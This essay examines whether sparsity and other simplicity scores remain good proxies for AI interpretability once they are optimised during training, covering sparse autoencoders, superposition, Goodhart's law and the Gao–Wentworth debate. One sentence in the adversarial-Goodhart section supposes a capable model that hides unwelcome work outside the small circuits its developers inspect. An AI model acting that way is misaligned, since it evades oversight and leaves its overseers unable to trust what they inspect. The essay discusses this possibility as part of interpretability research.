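# Can numerical simplicity scores survive being used as training objectives for legible AI?

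## What a simplicity score is and how it becomes a training objective

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Developers design a training process, and that process, rather than the developers, sets the millions or billions of numbers on which a modern AI system runs, mostly in arrangements that nobody can read. Some researchers try to decipher the finished system. Others change the training to produce a more readable system, and for that they need a quantity that a computer can raise or lower many thousands of times without human input. They usually choose a count of how many parts the system has, or how many are in use at one time. Fewer parts should make a system easier to read, but whether that remains true after training has pushed the count down is a separate question.

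### Legibility, and the numbers that stand in for it

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls an AI system legible to the extent that researchers and engineers can understand how it represents concepts internally. But people can feel they understand something and be wrong. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say a person understands a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. Legibility in this sense is how quickly and correctly a person can work out what a system does, and predict what it will do, by reading its parts. If a model that approves loans is legible, an auditor who has read it can explain a particular refusal and predict the decision on the next applicant, and has a fair chance of spotting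 a mistaken rule.

A comprehension measure is taken from people. An experimenter can time readers, or give them a new input and ask them to predict the model's output. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of human-centred work on explainable AI, lists this prediction test and two others. In forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what change to the input would change the output.

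A simplicity score is a number computed from a program or model alone, without human participants. Examples are the number of lines, the number of nonzero weights, and cyclomatic complexity, which counts independent paths through a piece of code. Leaving people out makes the score easy to compute and repeatable, but it also means that any connection with legibility is an empirical claim that needs checking. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished such scores from evaluations that involve people, and considered them most appropriate once experiments on people had validated the type of model or the penalty in question. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, is stricter and accepts them only as a supplement to human studies.

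*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives a practical reason why researchers train on scores anyway. Training adjusts a model by computing, for every number inside it, which direction of change would improve the result. Human ratings don't provide these directions, and they take far too long to collect.

### What there is to count inside a network

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to its weights, and applies a fixed function to the results, often ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The layer's outputs are called activations, and a neuron is one position in the list of outputs. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay the same once training ends.

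Some neurons stand for one thing, but others respond to several. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They therefore took the basic unit to be the feature, a pattern that responds to some property of the input, and identified it with a direction, which is a particular mixture of one or more neurons. A circuit is a set of features, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out one behaviour, such as recognising a car from its wheels and windows.

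Why would one neuron serve for cats and cars? The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Suppose two neurons have to store three features, the amounts of red, green and blue. Give each colour a direction, 120 degrees apart:

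$$\text{red}=(1,0),\quad \text{green}=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad \text{blue}=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Pure red produces the activations (1, 0). We can read the colours back by projecting these activations onto each colour's direction, which gives 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others. ReLU then sets the negative values to zero. When red and green are both at full strength, the projections are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so we recover the right colours but at half their strength, an error called interference. When all three colours can appear together, a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both produce the activations (1/3, 0), so we can't tell them apart. This ambiguity goes away if inputs never contain all three colours at once.

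Overlapping therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero on any given input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They were cautious about how far this carries over to large networks. They also considered three definitions of "feature" without committing to any, which matters for anyone who wants to count features, because there is no agreed list of them.

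Two measures of sparsity recur throughout the field. L0 is the number of nonzero values in a list, and L1 is the sum of their absolute values. The dark red has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 1/3, while the salmon has an L0 of 3 and an L1 of 7/3. A researcher who sees the activations (1/3, 0) and prefers the sparser explanation will therefore choose dark red by either measure. That is correct if inputs really are sparse, but if the input was salmon, the sparser explanation is wrong.

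Either measure can apply to activations or to weights, and the two are easy to confuse. When few features are active, a reader has little to look at for one input, while having few nonzero weights leaves few connections to trace over all inputs. A model can have few active features on each input and still have many nonzero weights, or the reverse.

### The loss of a sparse autoencoder

The most common way to train on a sparsity score is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to read. It rewrites each list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary's entries are called latents, and a latent may or may not match a feature of the model. An encoder computes a list $f(x)$ of how strongly each latent is active, and a decoder adds up the latents' directions, weighted by those strengths,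 to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In the colour example, $x$ is the pair of activations and $f(x)$ is the three amounts of colour, but the SAE would have to learn the three directions.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

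The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the L1 norm of the latents. Lambda, which the researcher fixes before training, sets how much extra error is worth accepting to reduce the L1 norm by one unit. When lambda is zero, the score has no influence.

A single latent shows what lambda does. If the correct strength is 1 and the latent takes the value $f$, the loss is $(1-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is smallest at $f=1-\lambda/2$. The latent settles at 0.9 when lambda is 0.2, at 1/2 when lambda is 1, and at zero when lambda is 2 or more. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the case where lambda is 1 to illustrate what they call shrinkage. The penalty switches off latents whose contribution is small, as the researcher wanted, but it also has the unwanted effect of turning down all the others.

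L0 would be the more natural thing to penalise, but it changes only in jumps. Moving a latent from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the count unchanged, so L0 gives training no direction to follow. L1 gives a direction everywhere. There is also a theorem that when the dictionary is known and every small group of its directions is close enough to perpendicular, the list with the smallest L1 is exactly the true sparse one. But Levine points out that a trained network's dictionary is not known in advance.

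Newer designs target L0 more directly. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalises the count itself, using an approximation to handle its jumps, and aims for 80 or 160 active latents out of dictionaries of about 16,000 or 65,000. A top-k SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents on each input, so the score becomes a hard limit. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) combines a top-k limit with a small penalty on the size of the surviving latents. It sets lambda to 0.01 because larger values leave only a handful of latents that ever activate.

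### Four uses of a score

People do quite different things with the same number, and the differences matter more than the choice of number.

The mildest use of a simplicity score is to report it after training a model for accuracy, for example by computing the model's L0 and publishing the figure. Nothing optimizes the score in this case, at least until reviewers begin to reward low ones.

Using a simplicity score as a threshold creates only a little pressure to simplify. For example, a software team might reject any function whose cyclomatic complexity exceeds some limit. Because all functions within the limit are equally acceptable, the rule gives programmers no reason to simplify them further.

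Using a simplicity score to choose among finished candidates puts more optimization pressure on the score, and the pressure increases with the number of candidates. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained several SAEs for images of handwritten digits with different dictionary sizes, matched them on reconstruction error, and selected the one with the shortest description length, which is the number of bits needed to state an explanation.

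Training on the score changes the model itself, whereas reporting the score, setting a threshold on it or using it to choose between models leaves each model as it was. The score can enter training as a penalty, as in the SAE loss, or as a hard limit, such as a top-k rule. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) applied a hard limit to whole language models by capping the number of nonzero weights.

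The order is a rule of thumb. A tiny lambda may well distort less than a choice among a million candidates.

### Four ways for the link to break

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the relationship between a goal and the proxy that someone optimises in its place, and distinguishes four mechanisms. Below, the goal is understanding and the proxy is a simplicity score, with the sign flipped where necessary so that higher means simpler.

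Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high score on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error. If the score is $M=G+\text{noise}$, where $G$ is the goal, a high $M$ probably reflects both a high $G$ and a lucky draw of noise. For example, the shortest of fifty working programs is short partly because its author thought clearly and partly because they crammed three steps into a line. The program is still likely to be fairly readable, but less so than its length suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

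In extremal Goodhart, selecting on a score leads to extreme values where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. Suppose readers find an SAE with 60 active latents per input easier to follow than one with 300. That pattern may not extend to one active latent per input (an L0 of 1), which an SAE can reach by giving every input in the data its own dictionary entry. Such an SAE is a lookup table, and a reader learns nothing general from it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

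Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention improves the score without advancing the goal. Programmers who understand a problem tend to write code that is both short and clear. A minifier, which strips spaces and renames variables to single letters before a web page ships, also shortens code but doesn't make it clearer. In SAEs, halving every latent and doubling the length of every decoder direction cuts L1 by half but leaves the reconstruction and the set of active latents unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prevent this by fixing every direction at length one, which was an easy fix because the algebra is simple. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a messier example, in which informative answers tend to be long, so a learned measure of quality comes to reward length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better.

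Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, if a regulator fast-tracks credit models with fewer than ten rules, a vendor might qualify by packing six conditions into each rule. The second party could also be an AI system. A capable model that knew its developers inspected only small circuits would have a reason to do unwelcome work elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied models too weak for such strategies and warns that its results may not hold for models capable of them. Ordinary training on a penalty involves no second party, so any loopholes it finds are unintentional and count as extremal or causal Goodhart.

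### Picking the best of 1,000

How much does a moderately good score buy? Suppose a researcher has 1,000 finished models, and that across such models score and understanding are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and the average of one rises in a straight line with the other) with a correlation of 0.5. In the $M=G+\text{noise}$ picture, this is a score whose noise has three times the variance of the goal. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Understanding then equals half the score plus an independent remainder:

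$$U=0.5\,S+0.87\,Z$$

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The choice did not depend on the remainder $Z$, so $Z$ averages zero, and the winner's expected understanding is 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62 standard deviations above the mean. If readers predict the average model correctly 60% of the time, with a standard deviation of 10 points across models, they would predict the winner correctly about 76% of the time. The figure would be 92% if the winner's understanding were as far above the mean as its score.

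That is a large gain from a mediocre score. The winner is worse than the average model only about one time in thirty. Selecting from more candidates improves understanding further. With 100,000 candidates, the score reaches 4.39 and understanding reaches 2.20. The gap between them widens, but understanding never falls. If the assumptions of this calculation held everywhere, there would be no reason to limit how hard we optimise simplicity scores.

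These are strong assumptions, however. One is normality, which is easily violated. Suppose one model in 10,000 is a trick that scores 6 standard deviations above average for reasons unrelated to clarity, while its understanding is 2 standard deviations below average. The correlation over all models still rounds to 0.50, so a study of a few hundred models would not reveal the problem, but selecting models by score would give completely different results.

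| Candidates | Expected understanding, all normal | Expected understanding, one trick per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.28 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | −0.56 |
| 100,000 | 2.20 | −2.00 |

The trick models are a crude version of a long tail in the discrepancy between a measure and its goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is merely useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy, with long tails favouring the strong one.

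The calculation also assumes that the candidates come from the population in which the correlation was measured, and that choosing a model doesn't change it. Training on the score violates both assumptions. A researcher choosing among existing models can pick a trick model only if one is already there. Training changes the weights step by step in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it can reach a trick model even if such models were rare among those not trained on the score. It can also produce models outside the range in which the correlation was measured. A language model with 999 of every 1,000 weights at zero, like the sparsest of those that Gao and colleagues trained, is far sparser than anything ordinary training produces. The correlation of 0.5 is not evidence about such models. Understanding might be worse than the straight line predicts, or it might be better if a reader's difficulty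 drops suddenly once a circuit is small enough to hold in mind.

Sharkey and colleagues expect sparsity to break down as a proxy under enough optimisation pressure. Their evidence includes feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one. Only people trying to read optimised models can settle whether they are right. Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition, that a penalty first be validated on people, is not quite enough. If the models used in the validation weren't trained for the score, the results support reporting the score and selecting mildly on it, but they don't test what happens when models are trained on it.

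## The case for training on simplicity scores

Researchers who train on sparsity don't usually claim that it is the same as legibility. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They argue that training needs a target a computer can evaluate, and that sparsity is a good first guess they can improve over time.

### Why people can't supply the training signal

Training uses the derivatives of the loss to decide how to change each weight. When the loss is a formula, calculus gives the derivatives for all the weights at once, with a few times the computation needed to run the model. A reader's rating is not a formula, though a researcher could still estimate the derivatives by nudging one weight at a time and asking for a new rating after each nudge. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a small language model with more than 20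 million weights, trained for 300,000 steps. One rating per weight per step would come to more than six trillion ratings. Most of them would be useless, because a reader who doesn't notice the nudge gives the same rating as before, which makes the estimated derivative zero. L0 has the same problem, but L1 can be used in its place, and nobody has an equivalent substitute for a reader's rating. Ratings from a language model aren't differentiable either, as Ayonrinde and colleagues note.

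One way around the problem is to fit a second network to people's ratings and then optimise that network's predictions, as AI companies do when they train chatbots on human preferences. But the predicted rating is also a proxy, and optimising it has its own Goodhart effects.

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, kept people involved by asking them much less often. They first trained a varied set of sufficiently accurate models without human input. Then they timed people working out a model's prediction from a diagram, used a statistical model to predict which untested models would be quickest to read, and tested those next. They also ran simulations in which one simplicity score stood in for the true human response. The best model by one score sometimes ranked far down by another, and estimating the right score from a small sample of inputs worked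 better than computing the wrong score exactly.

That weakens the argument, but only to a limited extent. Lage and colleagues chose among finished models, and a few dozen human measurements can be enough for that choice but not for guiding millions of small changes to weights. The premise would be false if someone trained a model on measured comprehension at a reasonable cost and readers understood it better than an equally accurate sparse model.

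### The ambiguity that sparsity removes

Needing a computable score is no reason to pick sparsity in particular. The reason for that is geometric. Suppose two neurons carry two features, A in the direction (1, 0) and B in the direction (0, 1), and a researcher who sees only the activations wants to find A and B. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees:

$$u=(0.71,\ 0.71),\qquad v=(-0.71,\ 0.71)$$

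Activations of (1, 0) equal 0.71*u* − 0.71*v*, and activations of (0, 1) equal 0.71*u* + 0.71*v*. The new pair reconstructs everything perfectly, as does a pair turned by any other angle, so reconstruction error gives the researcher no reason to prefer A and B. The sparsity measures do differ:

| Active features | Activations | L0 with A, B | L0 with *u*, *v* | L1 with A, B | L1 with *u*, *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
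| A only | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| B only | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

If inputs contain one feature at a time, A and B give the sparser description and the researcher finds them. (The ReLU in an SAE rules out the negative amount of *v*, but an SAE has latents to spare and can learn −*v* as a separate latent, which brings the ambiguity back.)

The last row shows that this result depends on how often the features occur together. If a fraction *p* of inputs contain both features, the average L1 is 1 + *p* for the true pair and 1.41 for the turned one, so the true pair has the lower average only when *p* is below about 41%. Above that, minimising L1 favours *u*, which stands for "A and B together". *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) covers the limiting case, in which two features always occur together and no reconstruction objective can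 separate them without further assumptions.

### Conditions for recovering the true features

With more features than neurons, the researcher needs stronger conditions. When the dictionary is known, the condition depends on its spark, the smallest number of directions that can cancel out when added in nonzero amounts. A list of amounts is *k*-sparse if at most *k* of them are nonzero. If the spark is greater than 2*k*, any activations have at most one *k*-sparse explanation, because subtracting one explanation from a different one would give a combination of at most 2*k* directions that cancels out, which the spark condition forbids. The red, green and blue directions of the earlier colour example have a spark of 3, which is enough when one colour appears at a time but not when two do, since red plus green produces the same activations as a negative amount of blue.

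An SAE must also learn the dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that this is possible in principle. Suppose the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition, every sample is *k*-sparse, and the samples are numerous and varied enough. Then any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly with *k*-sparse amounts is the true one, apart from the order and scale of its directions.

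The case of one active feature shows why. Given one sample of each feature alone, a rival dictionary must represent each sample with a single direction, so every true direction is a multiple of some rival direction. Two true directions can't be multiples of the same rival direction, because they would then be parallel and the spark would be 2. The rival dictionary is therefore the true one, reordered and rescaled.

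For larger *k* the theorem requires a great deal of data. One version needs *k* + 1 random samples from every possible set of *k* features. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 80 active latents out of 4,096 on Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google. If the model had 4,096 features with 80 active at a time, that version would require more than 10<sup>170</sup> samples.

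There is also the matter of finding the sparse explanation once it is unique. Minimising L1 is certain to find it if

$$(2k-1)\,\mu<1$$

where $\mu$, the coherence, is the largest overlap (absolute inner product) between any two of the dictionary's unit-length directions. Gemma-2 2B has 2,304 activations per layer, and 4,096 directions in that many dimensions must include two that overlap by at least 0.014. So the guarantee stops at 36 active latents, however well someone arranges the directions. These are worst-case conditions, and recovery can succeed where they fail. But they don't license anyone to assume that an SAE has found the true features.

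Wang and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They generated the data from 100 features in 80 dimensions, five active at a time, which almost certainly satisfies the spark condition. They matched each learned direction to a true one and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An ordinary top-k SAE averaged 0.48. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the SAE's reconstruction was not exact; training didn't reach the solution the theorem describes. A variant that also forces the latents into a fixed order of importance reached 0.81, with a lower reconstruction error.

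Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test on real language. In their model, trained on children's stories, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block can be active at once, so the true directions that make up the block's output are known. They gave an SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. The average similarity between a true direction and its closest latent was 0.465, compared with about 0.24 expected for random directions. A transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input instead of copying the output, scored 0.709.

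I take both results as evidence that sparsity helps but is not enough by itself, and that adding a further constraint helps more.

### Adding constraints one at a time

Leo Gao, the lead author of the work on weight-sparse transformers, defends that weaker claim. SAEs assume, crudely, that few features are active at a time. This assumption is far from sufficient to determine the right features, because a large dictionary offers countless sparse ways of rewriting the same activations, and the easiest to find might all have been meaningless. Yet many latents turned out to respond to recognisable concepts. Gao infers that SAE latents are closer to the network's own concepts than neurons are, and that researchers can therefore make progress before they have a nearly complete theory of what those concepts look like.

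The next guess was that features also interact sparsely. Earlier circuits built from SAE latents could have thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. Capping the number of nonzero weights produced much simpler circuits, about sixteen times smaller than those in comparable dense models, whose weights are mostly nonzero. Gao considers training a new model from scratch an unfortunate side effect of this constraint, but it may be avoidable. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that takes a trained model and sparsifies its attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. This also produces smaller circuits.

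Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size in their models, which keep one activation in four, but too much made it worse. Sparse weights also let them leave more activations nonzero before neurons began responding to several unrelated things. If two moderate constraints can replace one extreme constraint, neither score has to be pushed so far outside the range in which it tracks understanding, which is where the Goodhart problem arises.

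All this assumes that researchers can tell whether a new constraint has helped, which John Wentworth, a critic of the approach, doubts. Circuit size is a poor test, because a cap on weights limits nearly the same thing that a count of connections measures. Gao and colleagues checked three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, but they picked ones that looked simple. The argument would be much weaker if further constraints kept shrinking circuits while readers got no better at predicting the model. It would also be much weaker if SAEs found recognisable concepts just as often in networks with random weights, because the concepts would then tell us little about what a network learned in training.

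### What a readable model is good for if it lags behind

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of equal ability. Gao thinks that range is pessimistic because the team put little effort into efficiency, but doesn't expect sparse training to become as efficient as frontier training. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes it as a challenge to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

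Proponents think an interpretable model would be well worth having even if it were weaker than frontier models. Gao and colleagues propose building a series of interpretable models, up to the level of GPT-3 (2020), for researchers to study as biologists study model organisms. If transformers of all sizes learn the same circuit patterns, a catalogue of patterns from these models would help researchers decide what to look for in frontier models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also describes this plan. In Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, researchers would devise better interpretability metrics, optimise them until they had an interpretable GPT-1, and use what they learned from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. Gao expects researchers to find flaws in the metrics along the way and replace those metrics.

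One encouraging example of transfer comes from a sparse model that determines how to close a nested list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long enough list would dilute the average and make the model fail, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which is some evidence that sparse and dense models share mechanisms, though only for small models. If dense models turned out to solve the same tasks by unrelated means, or if the patterns changed with scale, we would learn little about other models by studying the readable ones.

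A large gap may not be inevitable either. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model with interpretability as part of the objective. They report that it competes with open models trained on 2 to 16 times more compute. Their method ties the model's outputs to human concepts, so the result is more relevant to how interpretable training affects performance in general than to sparsity.

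Sheer volume is a harder problem. According to one reply to Gao's essay, AI systems inherit so much of the world's detail that no person could hold it all in mind, and fully answering even one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Proponents want to automate the reading. Gao and colleagues suspect that automated interpretability has lacked simple enough parts to work on, and that sparse models would supply them.

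Two experiments support training on simplicity scores. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 100 random neurons, then use each description to guess which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. The guesses were right 87% of the time for their sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss, where chance is 50%. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ran a similar test on single weights. They deleted a weight, collected the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to identify such places. They then restored the weight only at the places the program picked out in new text, and checked whether this recovered the model's performance. In their fairest comparison, between two models of the same design trained on the same stories,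 9.6% of the sparse model's nonzero weights passed the strictest version of the test, against 1.5% of the dense model's. For Gao and colleagues' model the figure was 15%, so the test found no reliable short description for the other 85% of its nonzero weights.

Both experiments used a language model as the reader. The argument assumes that what becomes easier for a language model to describe also becomes easier for people to understand. The argument would fail if people given these descriptions could predict the sparse model no better than the dense one.

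## The case against training on simplicity scores

Critics object to training on simplicity scores for different reasons. John Wentworth thinks researchers don't know which structure to train for and can't find out by trial and error. Dror Feitelson, who studies how programmers read code, thinks readers differ too much for one score to suit them all. Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher, thinks ordinary training already produces readable networks, which would make a simplicity penalty unnecessary.

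### Guessing the right structure

Wentworth presents the problem as a dialogue with two imaginary colleagues. The first suggests building networks structured as decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of simple questions and are easy to follow when small. Wentworth answers that researchers tried something close to this in the 2000s with random forests, which combine many trees. People who examined a forest closely could often find some structure that made sense, but nobody could look at one and say what its parts represented. Forests also performed poorly by today's standards.

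Wentworth argues that the world has its own structure, which a network trained on the world largely shares. Picking an architecture or a penalty in advance means guessing at that structure. Wentworth compares this to drawing a map of New York City without going there or looking at another map. The first attempt will be wrong, and changing a few streets without looking at the city won't fix it.

The second colleague proposes sparsity. Wentworth agrees that there is a lot of sparsity in the world, but thinks this leaves most of the design undecided. An L1 penalty is a convenient way to get something roughly sparse, but it may not be the right sparse thing. The designer also has to choose whether to penalize activations or weights, where in the network to apply the penalty, and what to combine it with. Wentworth wants evidence for each choice that rules out the alternatives.

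Wentworth argues that designers learn too little from a failed design to improve it by trial and error. A network trained on the wrong guess looks like a mess, which shows that the guess was wrong but not what would have been right.

Researchers can find a readable design much faster when they can measure partial progress. Suppose a design involves 20 yes-or-no choices, and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations gives a readable network. If all the others are equally unreadable, each failure rules out only one combination, and a researcher who tries them in random order needs about 524,000 attempts on average. But if every correct choice makes the network a little more readable, the researcher can change one choice at a time, keep the changes that help, and finish within 21 attempts.

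Gao thinks reality is closer to the second case, because SAEs found recognisable concepts despite starting from a crude assumption. Wentworth's second colleague similarly argues that if different learning systems converge on the same natural concepts, a roughly correct guess should be good enough to start from. Wentworth replies that a researcher with good enough feedback to get that close would already have a much clearer picture than anyone has now.

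The best examples of graded feedback come from artificial settings. Wang and colleagues could tell that forcing an SAE's latents into a fixed order brought the latents closer to the true features, but only because they had generated the data themselves. Researchers studying real networks have had less information to work with, and having a number to improve evidently does not guarantee informative feedback. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recalls spending the first half of 2024 trying to improve "pretty mediocre metrics" of how well SAEs reconstruct a model in an interpretable way, and doubts having learned much from it.

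A developer who replied to Wentworth had more mixed results after spending months designing an activation function to make the neurons of a DNA language model readable. Many neurons did match recognisable concepts. But the developer had also hoped to find one neuron for each of two known patterns, both palindromes 22 base pairs long, and instead found a group of neurons that each responded to one position within the palindromes. The model handled at least one of the patterns well without a single direction for it. The most helpful tool was a chart of how similar the activations were at each pair of positions, and the developer doubted that any obvious sparsity technique would have made the structure in the chart much clearer. A penalty that favoured one neuron per pattern would have pushed this model away from the arrangement that training had reached.

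### How hard to push

Even a researcher with roughly the right structure in mind has to decide how strongly to enforce it. In another reply to Wentworth, a commenter argues that a weak penalty leaves the network nearly as messy as before, while a strong one removes the flexibility that makes deep learning work. The commenter cites the 100- to 1,000-fold extra compute that weight-sparse models need, but thinks someone might still find a useful strength in between by adjusting the penalty as they go.

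The mathematics of penalties gives some support to that hope. Take the earlier example of a single latent whose correct strength is 1, with a loss of $(1-f)^2+\lambda f$:

| Lambda | Reduction in L1 | Added squared error | Error per unit of L1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first reductions in the score add the least error. The same is true of any smooth score and smooth loss near a well-behaved minimum, where a small lambda lowers the score in proportion to lambda but raises the error only in proportion to lambda squared. A light penalty therefore improves the score with almost no increase in error.

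But a better score at a low setting is useful only if the model is also easier to read, and a latent at 0.9 is exactly as hard to interpret as the same latent at 1. If legibility improves steadily as the penalty rises, a moderate setting gets much of the benefit with little downside. If people can follow a circuit only once it has, for example, fewer than a dozen parts, then a penalty too weak to shrink it that far doesn't help, and the dial argument is right. Researchers can't determine from the scores which of these is true, because the scores don't measure whether people can understand the model.

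The best reply to the dial argument comes from the person who made it. A constraint hurts performance only when it interferes with the structure that training would otherwise find. A constraint that matches that structure narrows the search, so it should make the model more capable as well as easier to read. For example, each strand of DNA determines the other, and models built to treat the two readings of a sequence alike trained far more quickly than models without that constraint. In a smaller example, the ordered SAE that Wang and colleagues trained recovered the true features better and had a lower reconstruction error.

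If this reply is right, performance can supply some of the graded feedback that Wentworth thinks designers lack, because a constraint that hurts performance more reflects a worse guess. By that standard, a 100-fold loss of efficiency is a bad sign for weight sparsity, even if better engineering could reduce it. The DNA example also supports Wentworth to some extent. Biologists already knew about the symmetry of the two strands, so the developer didn't discover it by trying out penalties. Wentworth recommends this approach of studying a system before deciding how to represent it.

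The same commenter also warns that researchers who found the right constraints might make models much more capable before understanding them well enough to make them safe. Gao doubts this, and thinks the same effort spent on ordinary capabilities research would improve efficiency far more.

### Readers differ

Wentworth's argument does not rule out that someone might find a correct score. Feitelson (2023), in *From Code Complexity Metrics to Program Comprehension*, doubts that a comprehensive score is possible, at least for code.

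A programmer turns ideas and abstractions into instructions for a computer, and the reader has to work back from the instructions to the ideas. How hard this is depends partly on the reader's expectations. Someone who learned to program in Python is used to implicit loops, while someone used to explicit loops may struggle with them. A variable name that seemed obvious to the author can mislead another developer. The difficulty in these cases comes from a mismatch between two people, not from a fault in the code. Feitelson concludes that a score computed from the code cannot, by definition, capture such mismatches, and suspects that the code's complexity may not even be the main factor in whether people understand it.

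The argument applies even to scores that nobody has invented yet. Suppose Ana finds program P easier to read than program Q, and Ben finds Q easier to read than P. Any score must rank one program above the other or tie them, so it is wrong about at least one of these readers, however good the data about the programs is.

How much damage this does depends on the way in which readers differ. Write the understanding that reader *r* gets from program *p* as

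$$U_{pr}=a_p+b_r+c_{pr}$$

where $a_p$ is how easy the program is on average, $b_r$ is how good the reader is, and $c_{pr}$ is whatever makes this program unusually easy or hard for this reader. Differences in $b_r$ do no harm. If Ben is slower than Ana at everything, they still agree about which program is clearer. The trouble comes only from $c_{pr}$, because the best possible score would recover $a_p$ exactly and have no access to the rest. Across programs, its correlation with one person's understanding would be

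$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{var}(a)}{\operatorname{var}(a)+\operatorname{var}(c)}}$$

This correlation is 0.71 when the two variances are equal and 0.5 when the individual variance is three times as large. In the earlier calculation, picking the best of 1,000 models gave a large gain even at a correlation of 0.5. So a score can be useful to each reader even when readers disagree a great deal.

That calculation was about choosing among existing models, however, whereas training could exploit the differences between readers. A model trained to be clear to the average reader might rely on conventions that most people know and some don't. The average would hide the readers who couldn't follow it at all, which is a problem if the auditor is one of them.

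A proponent can answer that a score doesn't have to suit everyone. The people who audit credit models for a bank have similar training and can learn the same conventions, so a score validated on them could work well for them. Feitelson also wants researchers to keep measuring, and calls for more experiments with novices, professionals and end users to show where the scores fail.

Neural networks may be a harder case than code. A reader of code can usually assume that its author wanted other people to understand it. Ordinary training does not aim to make a network understandable, and a network has no variable names. The DNA developer who looked for one neuron per pattern expected to find it because of biology textbooks, not because of anything in the model, and counting active neurons would not have revealed the mismatch between that expectation and the model.

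### Networks that may not need a penalty

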